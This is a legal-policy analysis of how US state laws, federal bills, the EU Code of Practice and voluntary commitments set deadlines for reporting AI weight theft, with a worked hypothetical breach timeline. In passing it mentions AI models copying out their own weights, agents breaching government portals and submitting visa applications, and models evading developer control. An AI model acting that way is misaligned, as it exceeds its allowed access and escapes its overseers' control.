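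The evidence from these fields supports a deadline of about three days for a brief, confidential notice of a probable weight theft, though it gives little reason to prefer three days to five. Fifteen days is much harder to defend, because a developer can describe an apparent theft long before it finishes investigating, and some records at other companies may be gone by the fifteenth day.

### OpenAI's voluntary targets

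In September 2026, OpenAI set itself disclosure deadlines. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers unexpected or concerning behavior by OpenAI's models. It would seem to cover a model that copied its own weights without permission, but not a theft by an outside hacker. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate heading for external reporting of critical safety incidents.

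Under OpenAI's new disclosure process, any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those that involve other organizations, go on a slower track. The company may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it can delay details for security or legal reasons. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership.

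OpenAI's targets of six and 12 business days are at least eight and 16 calendar days. The longer target exceeds every window for reporting a weight breach, and the shorter one exceeds all but California's. But OpenAI's targets are for telling the public, which requires more caution than a confidential report. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. Earlier that month, The Next Web had pointed out that OpenAI has signed the European code, which does set deadlines, but only for reporting certain kinds of harm to authorities.

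Fried and Sabin do not specify when the six-day and 12-day periods begin. They could start when an employee flags the case or when reviewers decide which track it belongs on. If they start with the reviewers' decision, a case could wait three weeks for review and still meet the six-day target.

Either way, the targets would not measure how long OpenAI took to notice the behavior. OpenAI disclosed six incidents with the framework and said it had observed all of them in the previous six months, but one dated from October 2025. Both can be true if OpenAI first noticed the October incident more than four months after it happened.

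## Faster deadlines when danger is imminent

The usual reporting deadlines of 15 days or three days are too long when a critical safety incident is about to kill someone, so the California, New York and Illinois laws add a faster one. A developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that such an incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". This rule would rarely apply to the theft of a dangerous model, because under these laws a theft becomes a critical safety incident only after it has hurt someone.

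### What the developer must discover

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72-hour deadline applies when a developer has a formal determination, or grounds to believe, that an incident has occurred. The 24-hour deadline applies when the developer knows that the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. But a developer may know exactly how an intruder copied its weights without knowing what the intruder plans to do with them.

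"Discovers" probably also requires stronger evidence than "reasonable belief". The developer apparently has to know the facts that create the risk, though it doesn't have to be certain that someone will die, because a risk can exist even if the harm never comes. Suppose a developer has good but incomplete evidence that a criminal group used its stolen model to injure a hospital patient and is preparing another attack. That may be enough to start the 72-hour clock, but the 24-hour clock might not start until the developer confirms the evidence, even though the danger is more urgent.

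US consumer product law sets a short deadline without requiring that the danger be imminent. A manufacturer must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, even if the product has not hurt anyone.

The two deadlines in the AI laws run from different events, so the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger can fall after the ordinary one. If a developer in New York or Illinois learns sufficient facts at 9 a.m. on Monday, its ordinary report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it discovers the imminent danger at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, it has until 5 p.m. on Thursday to tell the police. The 24-hour deadline is earlier only if the developer discovers the danger within 48 hours of learning the facts. In California, it is earlier if the developer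 discovers the danger within 14 days of discovering the incident, so the rule can bring the deadline forward by much more there.

All three laws let the developer choose which authority is appropriate. The FBI would be an obvious choice if foreign hackers had the model, and local police might also need to know about a threat to a particular hospital. A developer in a hurry could choose the wrong one. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Developers could avoid this by agreeing on emergency contacts in advance.

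The laws don't specify what the 24-hour disclosure must contain, so a phone call would probably be enough. However, the disclosure may be less protected from public-records requests than an ordinary report. New York's exemption covers reports to the state's AI office, and the exemption in the Illinois General Assembly text covers reports to the Attorney General or the emergency management agency. Neither exemption mentions disclosures to the police, although other laws often protect the records of active investigations.

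### A dangerous theft with no victim

Suppose a criminal group steals a model that, in the developer's own tests, could break into the control systems of hospitals and power stations. The developer confirms the theft within a day, and nobody has been injured. Neither the 24-hour rule nor the ordinary deadlines apply in any of the three states, regardless of the model's test results.

The result is the same if the group announces that it will attack a hospital on Friday. The danger is imminent in the ordinary sense, but there is still no critical safety incident, so the rule does not apply. A responsible developer would call the FBI and the hospital immediately, but the state reporting laws would not require it to call either.

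On Friday, the attack disables the hospital's equipment and a patient suffers a minor injury. Once the developer connects the injury with its stolen model, it knows of a critical safety incident. The 24-hour clock starts only if the developer discovers that someone else is in imminent danger, for example because the group has named a second hospital as a target. If the police arrest the group that evening and recover the only known copy, the developer has the full 15 days or 72 hours to report. When an outsider or employee steals the weights, the 24-hour rule can help protect only the victims who come after the first.

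A state attorney general could argue that legislators can't have intended this, because the point of a rule about imminent danger is to prevent injuries. A court might then read "critical safety incident" in the 24-hour rule loosely enough to include a theft that was about to lead to an injury. But the laws define the term, and the Illinois definition applies throughout the Act.

Under the strict reading, the 24-hour rule can still apply before anyone is hurt, because the deception branch doesn't require an injury. If a model copied out its own weights in a way that met that branch's conditions, the rule could apply as soon as the developer discovered that lives were in imminent danger.

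### What the FRONTIER bill would change

The FRONTIER bill before the U.S. House keeps the 24-hour rule but drops the harm condition for weight breaches. In the example, the developer would have to report the group's threat against the hospital within 24 hours. It might have to report earlier, when it confirms the theft, if criminals' possession of such a model is itself an imminent risk.

The bill also words the rule differently. Its deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident that poses an imminent risk, rather than when the developer discovers *that* the incident poses one, as under the state laws. Read literally, the bill could start the deadline before the developer knows about the danger. Suppose a developer discovers a theft on Monday and learns on Thursday that the thieves had been preparing a lethal attack since the weekend. An official could argue that the 24 hours began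 on Monday. That reading would encourage developers to assess the danger quickly, but it could also penalize one that had no way of knowing about the attack.

Another change in wording could leave the Department of Commerce without the most urgent reports. The bill requires a report to Commerce within 72 hours "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule, under which the developer reports to a law enforcement agency. A developer might conclude that once it has told law enforcement about an incident, it doesn't have to tell Commerce. The new Under Secretary for AI Security might then not learn of a theft that threatened lives, even though the developer would have to report an employee who opened a weight file out of curiosity. Congress could prevent this by expressly requiring both reports.

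### What "imminent" means when a thief could act at any time

Without the harm condition, the FRONTIER bill's 24-hour rule depends mainly on the word "imminent". The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as one that is "present or impending", but the rule doesn't use that term and refers instead to an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If a court applied the definition to the rule anyway, a present risk would be enough to trigger the 24-hour deadline, however long the harm might take to occur.

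The word "imminent" is hard to apply to a stolen model because the thief may use it tomorrow, in two years or never, and the developer usually cannot find out which. Other areas of law offer two ways to think about the problem.

In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated soil, the US Supreme Court said that hazardous waste presents an imminent danger only if the threat exists now, though its effects may come later. By analogy, a stolen model that can already break into hospital systems could pose an imminent risk from the day of the theft. The analogy is imperfect because a stolen model, unlike toxic waste, can't harm people until someone uses it.

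US workplace safety law ties imminence to how quickly the government can act. The Occupational Safety and Health Act describes an imminent danger as one that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" immediately, or before inspectors could remove it through normal enforcement. For a stolen AI model, the equivalent test would be whether it is likely to kill someone before an ordinary report could lead to any action.

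The two approaches can give different results. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 30% chance the thief will use the model in a lethal attack within a year, and that every day is equally likely. The chance of an attack is then 30% × 3 ÷ 365, or about 0.25%, in the next three days and about 1.2% in the next 15. The threat exists now, so it might be imminent under the reasoning in *Meghrig*. But few people would expect a death within three days on those odds, so it probably wouldn't be imminent under the workplace test.

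Neither percentage accounts for how many people the attack would kill. If it would kill 1,000, the expected number of deaths in the next three days would be about 2.5, which is a good reason to report quickly. But an attack in those three days would still be unlikely, and a court that took "imminent" to mean "soon" could reject the argument.

Evidence about the thief can show whether danger is imminent. The danger is more immediate if the thief has threatened to attack on a specific date, bought access to a hospital's network, or found a buyer with a record of lethal attacks. Intelligence agencies are more likely than the developer to have such evidence, but they may not know that it concerns a stolen model until the developer reports the theft. A developer that waits for proof of imminent danger may therefore be waiting for information the government already has.

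Legislators could avoid this by basing the 24-hour deadline on what the model can do. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER bill would both require large developers to set thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A law could require 24-hour notice whenever a developer had good grounds to believe that someone had stolen a model above such a threshold. The developer would have tested the model before the theft, so it wouldn't need to guess the thief's intentions. The main weakness is that developers could set their thresholds too high, so a regulator would have to review them.

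A narrow reading of "imminent" matters less under the FRONTIER bill than it would in California. A developer that wrongly decided the danger was not imminent would still have to report to Commerce within 72 hours, so the mistake would delay the report by two days. If California dropped its harm condition but kept its 15-day deadline, the same mistake could delay the report by two weeks.

The voluntary federal guidance on AI agents from October 2026 uses broader language. Hoefer says it defines a near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. A reporting law that used "reasonably foreseeable" would much more clearly cover theft by someone with no known plans. It would probably also cover almost every theft of a capable model, so a separate, slower deadline would rarely apply.

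### Ongoing risks and Europe's two-day deadline

Moran's AI Incident Reporting bill in the U.S. House of Representatives partly avoids the problem by requiring expedited reports of any reportable activity that presents an "imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm". A stolen copy remains dangerous as long as someone can run it, so the theft of a capable model would usually present an ongoing risk even if no attack was imminent. The bill also doesn't limit "serious harm" to death or injury, so the theft of a model that could empty bank accounts might qualify.

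The bill leaves the length of the expedited deadline, in hours, to the Secretary of Commerce. Until the Secretary set it, a developer would know it had to report faster than usual but not how fast. The expedited deadline could also become the normal one for completed thefts, leaving the seven-day window mainly for failed attempts and near misses. Congressional leaders would then hear of most completed thefts within 48 hours of the Secretary receiving the report.

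The shortest deadline in the European Code of Practice is two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It applies only once the disruption has happened, so it would not yet apply if criminals were about to use a stolen model against a power grid. The theft itself, however, would already be reportable within five days. The rule does not require anyone to be hurt, which makes it broader than the American rules for this kind of attack.

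The "irreversible" standard is hard to meet, however. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the operators restored it within hours. A similar attack with a stolen model would be serious, but a signatory could argue that it was reversible and that a longer deadline applied. Where a theft counts as a serious incident under the AI Act, the Commission could argue that a provider delayed unduly if it knew of a planned attack but waited until the fifth day to report.

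The table shows how the fast rules apply to the model theft in the example, assuming that the developer knows the facts in the first column and that the thieves did not use the model itself to deceive anyone.

| Situation | State 24-hour rule | FRONTIER 24-hour rule | Expedited report under Moran's bill | EU two-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thieves' plans are unknown | No | Depends on the meaning of "imminent" | Probably, as an ongoing risk | No |
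| The thieves threaten to attack a hospital on Friday | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The attack injures a patient and the thieves name a second hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the disruption is serious and irreversible |
| An attack permanently disables a power station, with nobody hurt or in danger | No | No | Probably, if the thieves still have the model | Yes |

### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

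On October 9, 2026, the Trump administration demanded faster reports than any of these rules require. The leaders of its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that doing so was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement. The statement came after Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department website, none of which the department processed.

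The demand applies to all AI companies, but Curi and colleagues point out that the statement doesn't specify how the government would enforce it or what the penalties would be. The demand's legal force is also doubtful, because officials generally need a statute, or a regulation based on one, to impose a reporting duty on private companies. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the task force has no statutory authority.

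Companies still have reasons to comply, even though the statement doesn't create a legal deadline. The task force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and a Pentagon undersecretary. The Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which might include breaking a public promise to report incidents. The Pentagon can consider a company's conduct when it buys AI services.

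It is also unclear when "immediately" begins. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on October 8. The statement warned companies against "delayed notification" but didn't specify whether Anthropic had been too slow. A weight theft would naturally count as an incident "involving" a model, but the statement was mainly about models that had misused other organizations' systems, and it told companies to work with those organizations to prevent a repeat.

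Immediate disclosure also can't make up for slow detection. With the false tip to the Philadelphia police, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed what its model had done, so a duty to report immediately after discovery would have saved little time.

The administration has since begun designing a reporting process. The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and gave the job to Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a system meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. "Breaches" could easily include weight theft. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, so the system may be voluntary. It also appears not to have announced a reporting deadline in hours.

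When the task force adopted its charter at that meeting, it started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends on February 12, 2027, six weeks after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

The task force also discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences at its November 12 meeting, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). These reports could help in cases of stolen models, because a hospital or power company may see signs of an attack before the developer does. Officials could compare the victim's report with what developers had told them about thefts.

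### No theft deadline in the September accord or its follow-up

In its statement, the task force told companies to "honor their obligations" and referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. Six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, but the accord sets no deadline for reporting a theft. Its four commitments are internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding.

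The reports it does mention go to the board committee, not the government. Its security language mainly covers what models do. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes a commitment to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Those words would cover a model that broke into a server to store a copy of its own weights, but not a human hacker who stole the weights.

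On December 3, the companies and the task force agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By December 31, each company will form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. All five commitments remain voluntary, and none sets a deadline for reporting a theft.

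A company could use the minimum standards to commit to telling the government within 24 hours of finding good evidence that someone had taken its weights, and its new auditor could check whether it had kept that commitment. But the White House describes the controls as a way to keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that wanted its standards to cover theft by outsiders would probably have to add that itself.

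## One hypothetical theft dated under each rule

In this hypothetical theft, day counts start at the intruder's first access. The six reporting deadlines could fall as early as day 63, under the FRONTIER bill, or as late as day 229, under California's law.

### The breach

The developer in this example is imaginary, and so are the events.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | An intruder uses an engineer's credentials to open the weight storage |
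| 48 | An alert reports a large outgoing transfer, and an analyst closes it as a false alarm |
| 60 | A cloud provider warns the developer's security team that someone has abused the engineer's credentials |
| 63 | Investigators confirm that the intruder opened the weight files, but the records that would show copying have expired |
| 75 | A researcher finds a model running on a server abroad, and its files match the developer's |
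| 200 | Criminals use an AI model in an attack that injures one person |
| 214 | Police give the developer conclusive evidence that the attackers used the stolen copy |

The developer keeps its storage access logs for 90 days but its records of outgoing traffic for only 14. On day 60 the traffic records still went back to day 46, so they included the transfer that set off the alert. By day 63 they went back only to day 49. The developer lost its record of the transfer during the investigation because nobody stopped the automatic deletion.

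In this example, the developer has signed the European code, offers the model in Europe and falls under all three state laws. In the example, both federal bills have also become law, and the Department of Commerce has issued the regulations they need.

Applying every rule at once is partly artificial, because the July text of the FRONTIER bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would have overridden the state reporting rules. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on December 4 that a revised version would not override stronger state laws, and neither would two new rival bills. The dates below are based on the July text.

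### The deadlines

The table gives the earliest and latest start that a lawyer could reasonably defend under each regime. It treats every event as happening at the same hour of the day and ignores weekend extensions.

| Regime | Earliest start | Latest start | First report due | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER bill | Day 60 | Day 63 | Day 63 or 66 | Access alone is reportable; the warning may justify a reasonable belief, and the confirmation certainly does |
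| EU Code | Day 60 | Day 63 | Day 65 or 68 | Access to the weights can count as exfiltration; the developer is aware once it has good grounds, or at the latest once it has confirmation |
| AI Incident Reporting bill | Day 60 | Day 63 | Day 67 or 70 | Access is reportable; the developer must actually believe that it happened |
| New York | Day 214 | Day 214 | Day 217 | The breach must injure someone; the earlier of the law's two triggers applies |
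| Illinois | Day 214 | Day 214 | Day 217 | The breach must injure someone |
| California | Day 214 | Day 214 | Day 229 | The developer must discover that the breach injured someone |

The choice between day 60 and day 63 depends on what the cloud provider reported. If it reported that someone had used the credentials to open the weight storage from an unfamiliar country, the developer had good reason to believe a breach had occurred that day, or after a few hours of checking. If it reported only that the engineer's password was for sale on a criminal forum, the developer had only a reason to investigate, and the later date is easier to defend.

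If daily penalties apply to late reports, a developer that filed on the later date when the earlier one applied could owe up to $3 million under the FRONTIER bill and $6 million under Moran's.

The state deadlines have no such range, because in the example conclusive evidence arrives on day 214 and nothing links the injury to the theft before then. In practice, the evidence would probably arrive in pieces. If the developer had learned on day 205 that the attackers' software contained text typical of its model, New York or Illinois officials might argue for a deadline on day 208. California's reporting period would probably still start on day 214, when the developer arguably discovered the connection.

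When the copy turns up abroad on day 75, the Department of Commerce should already have two reports, and the EU's AI Office should have one. Moran's bill would then require a supplemental report about the copy. Under the European code, a developer that first reported on day 65 could wait to report the copy until its first update, due on day 93. If the incident was still unresolved, three more updates would be due before the attack on day 200. No state would have received a required report by then.

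The injury could also count as a separate serious incident under the European rules. If the injury was serious, the developer would have 15 days from learning of its model's involvement, so the deadline would be day 229, the same as in California. If the victim had died, the deadline would be day 224.

New York might learn of the theft sooner if it accepted the federal law as a substitute for its own reporting rule and the developer chose to comply that way. The New York State Senate text requires copies of the federal reports in that case, and the first would arrive by day 66, about five months before the state's own deadline.

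However, the developer might not choose this option, because missing the federal deadline would then also violate state law. It would risk a state penalty for failing to report a theft that the state's definition doesn't yet cover.

### Whether the day 48 alert could start a clock

The alert could not start any of the state clocks, because nobody had been hurt. It probably could not start the clocks under the other three regimes either, unless the analyst knew more than the alert showed.

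Moran's bill comes closest, because an alert is literally "evidence" of exfiltration. On that reading, the developer had to report by day 55, even though the chance of theft given a single alert was only about 4% in the earlier calculation.

If the analyst also knew that the engineer was on a flight without internet access, the chance would rise to 69%. The FRONTIER bill's deadline would then be day 51, and the European deadline would arguably be day 53.

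On day 60, an official could argue that the developer now had two pieces of evidence, the closed alert and the cloud provider's warning, even if different employees had handled them. After the alert alone, the odds of theft were 90 to 1,998. To make theft as likely as not, the warning would have to be about 22 times as likely to arrive if there had been a theft than if there hadn't (1,998 ÷ 90). A specific warning from the company that hosts the files could easily meet that test.

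This calculation would count the same evidence twice if the provider had sent its warning because it had noticed the same transfer. But the FRONTIER bill requires only a reasonable belief in unauthorized access, which is more likely than a completed theft. The old alert therefore makes day 60 somewhat easier to defend as the starting date and gives developers good reason to search their closed alerts as soon as a warning arrives.

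### Changing one fact at a time

Each column of the table changes one fact in the original example and keeps the rest wherever possible.

| Regime | Surviving logs show no copying | The thief is an employee with valid access | Nobody is ever hurt | A second attack looks imminent on day 214 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER bill | Day 63 or 66 | Between day 63 and day 78 | Day 63 or 66 | Day 63 or 66 for the theft; day 215 for the danger |
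| EU Code | Day 65 or 68; day 80 if access alone was not serious | Between day 65 and day 80 | Day 65 or 68 | Day 65 or 68 |
| AI Incident Reporting bill | Day 67 or 70 | Between day 67 and day 82 | Day 67 or 70 | Day 67 or 70 at the latest; the Secretary sets the faster deadline |
| New York and Illinois | Day 217 | Day 217 | Never | Day 215 for the danger; day 217 for the ordinary report |
| California | Day 229 | Day 229 | Never | Day 215 for the danger; day 229 for the ordinary report |

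**The logs survive.** Suppose the developer stops the automatic deletion on day 60. The traffic records cover days 46 to 63 and show that the transfer on day 48 was a routine backup and that nobody copied the weights during that period. The American deadlines stay the same because both federal bills cover access without copying and the state laws depend on the injury. In Europe, the developer could argue that access alone was not a "serious" breach and that its five days began when it learned of the stolen copy on day 75.

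The surviving records would not prove that the weights were safe, because they do not cover the first 46 days. The intruder could have copied the files then, which would explain the match on day 75. The developer's report on day 66 should therefore state which dates the records cover.

If the records had covered the whole intrusion and correctly showed no copying, no stolen copy would have been found or used in an attack. The developer would still have had to report under the federal bills and probably under the European code, but never to the states.

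**The thief is an employee.** Now suppose the engineer had permission to open the files and copied them herself. Her knowledge of the theft does not start the company's reporting clock on day 0. On day 63, investigators confirm only that she opened the files, which her job allowed. The cloud provider has warned of unusual activity on her account, but no traffic records remain to show what she did with the files.

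The developer could argue that it had nothing to report until the matching copy appeared on day 75. The deadlines would then be day 78 under the FRONTIER bill, day 80 under the European code and day 82 under Moran's bill. An official could answer that the alert and the provider's warning already justified a belief that she had copied the files, or that her permission never covered theft. Under either argument, the original dates would apply. The two sides' deadlines can differ by 15 days, the largest disagreement in any version of the example.

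The state deadlines do not change, because copying the weights without permission counts as exfiltration even if the engineer was allowed to open them.

**Nobody is ever hurt.** The federal and European deadlines are unaffected, since they fall months before the attack. The three state deadlines disappear.

They would not necessarily return if the attack caused enormous financial damage instead. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) covers losses above $1 billion only when the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A $2 billion cyberattack in which criminals closely directed the stolen model might not meet any of these conditions. California and Illinois use the same definition.

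State officials would be unlikely to learn of the theft from a developer's other filings. Large developers must send all three states summaries of certain risk assessments, usually every three months, but these cover the developer's internal use of its models, not a thief's use of a stolen copy.

The theft would probably also be missing from the anonymized incident reports that state agencies must produce each year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. In New York and Illinois, these reports must include any recommended changes to the law. Officials could therefore see no reported thefts and conclude that the definition needs no change, even though it doesn't require thefts like this one to be reported.

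**A second attack looks imminent.** If the evidence on day 214 also shows that the criminals are about to attack again and could kill someone, all three state laws require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority by day 215. That is two weeks before California's ordinary deadline.

The developer should still file the ordinary reports. New York's law and AGORA's copy of California's make the ordinary duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule. The phrase more naturally means that the 24-hour rule takes priority if the two conflict, and they don't conflict, because the developer can do both. A developer might argue that a call to the police replaces the ordinary reports, but that argument is weaker still in Illinois, where the law omits the phrase.

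The FRONTIER bill would also require a report to law enforcement by day 215. Under Moran's bill, an expedited report would probably have been due long before then, because a stolen copy running abroad on day 75 already posed an ongoing risk. The European code's two-day deadline would apply only if the attack on day 200 had done serious and irreversible damage to critical infrastructure, in which case the report would be due on day 216.

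### Where the 166 days come from

The earliest and latest deadlines in the original example are 166 days apart. The table starts with the FRONTIER bill's earliest deadline and changes one feature at a time until it reaches California's deadline.

| Change | New deadline | Days added |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER bill, with the clock starting at the warning | Day 63 | |
| Trigger: start at confirmation instead | Day 66 | 3 |
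| Reportable event: require an injury linked to the theft | Day 217 | 151 |
| Window: allow 15 days instead of three | Day 229 | 12 |

The harm condition accounts for 91% of the difference, the window for 7% and the trigger for 2%. These shares depend slightly on the order of the changes. If the harm condition came first, it would add 154 days and the trigger would add none, because the evidence on day 214 satisfies every trigger at once.

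Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) correctly describes the 72-hour window in Illinois as considerably shorter than California's. In this example, the shorter window brings the report forward by only 12 days, after both states have waited 151 days for an injury and proof of its cause. California's deadline would be day 78 if it kept its 15-day window but dropped the harm condition, and day 215 if it kept the harm condition but cut the window to 24 hours.

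These shares depend on the invented dates, especially the long gap before the attack. If the attack had come on day 90 and the developer had linked it to the theft on day 104, California's deadline would be day 119, and the harm condition would account for 41 of the 56 days between the first and last deadlines, or 73%. The window would account for more days than the harm condition only if the developer made the link less than 12 days after confirming the breach.

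The developer took 60 days to get its first good evidence of the breach. Every deadline includes those 60 days, so they don't affect the differences between the rules, but they make up nearly all of the time before the FRONTIER bill's earliest deadline on day 63. Shortening that bill's window from three days to one would make the deadline two days earlier, while a proper check of the alert could have made it 12 days earlier.

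If investigators had confirmed the breach on day 48, the deadlines would have been day 51 under the FRONTIER bill, day 53 under the European code and day 55 under Moran's bill. The three state deadlines would not have changed. A developer with excellent security could therefore know about the theft for more than five months before any state law required a report.

Slow attribution has the opposite effect. If the police had needed 30 days instead of 14 to connect the attack with the stolen copy, the federal and European deadlines for the theft would not change, but New York's and Illinois's would move to day 233 and California's to day 245.
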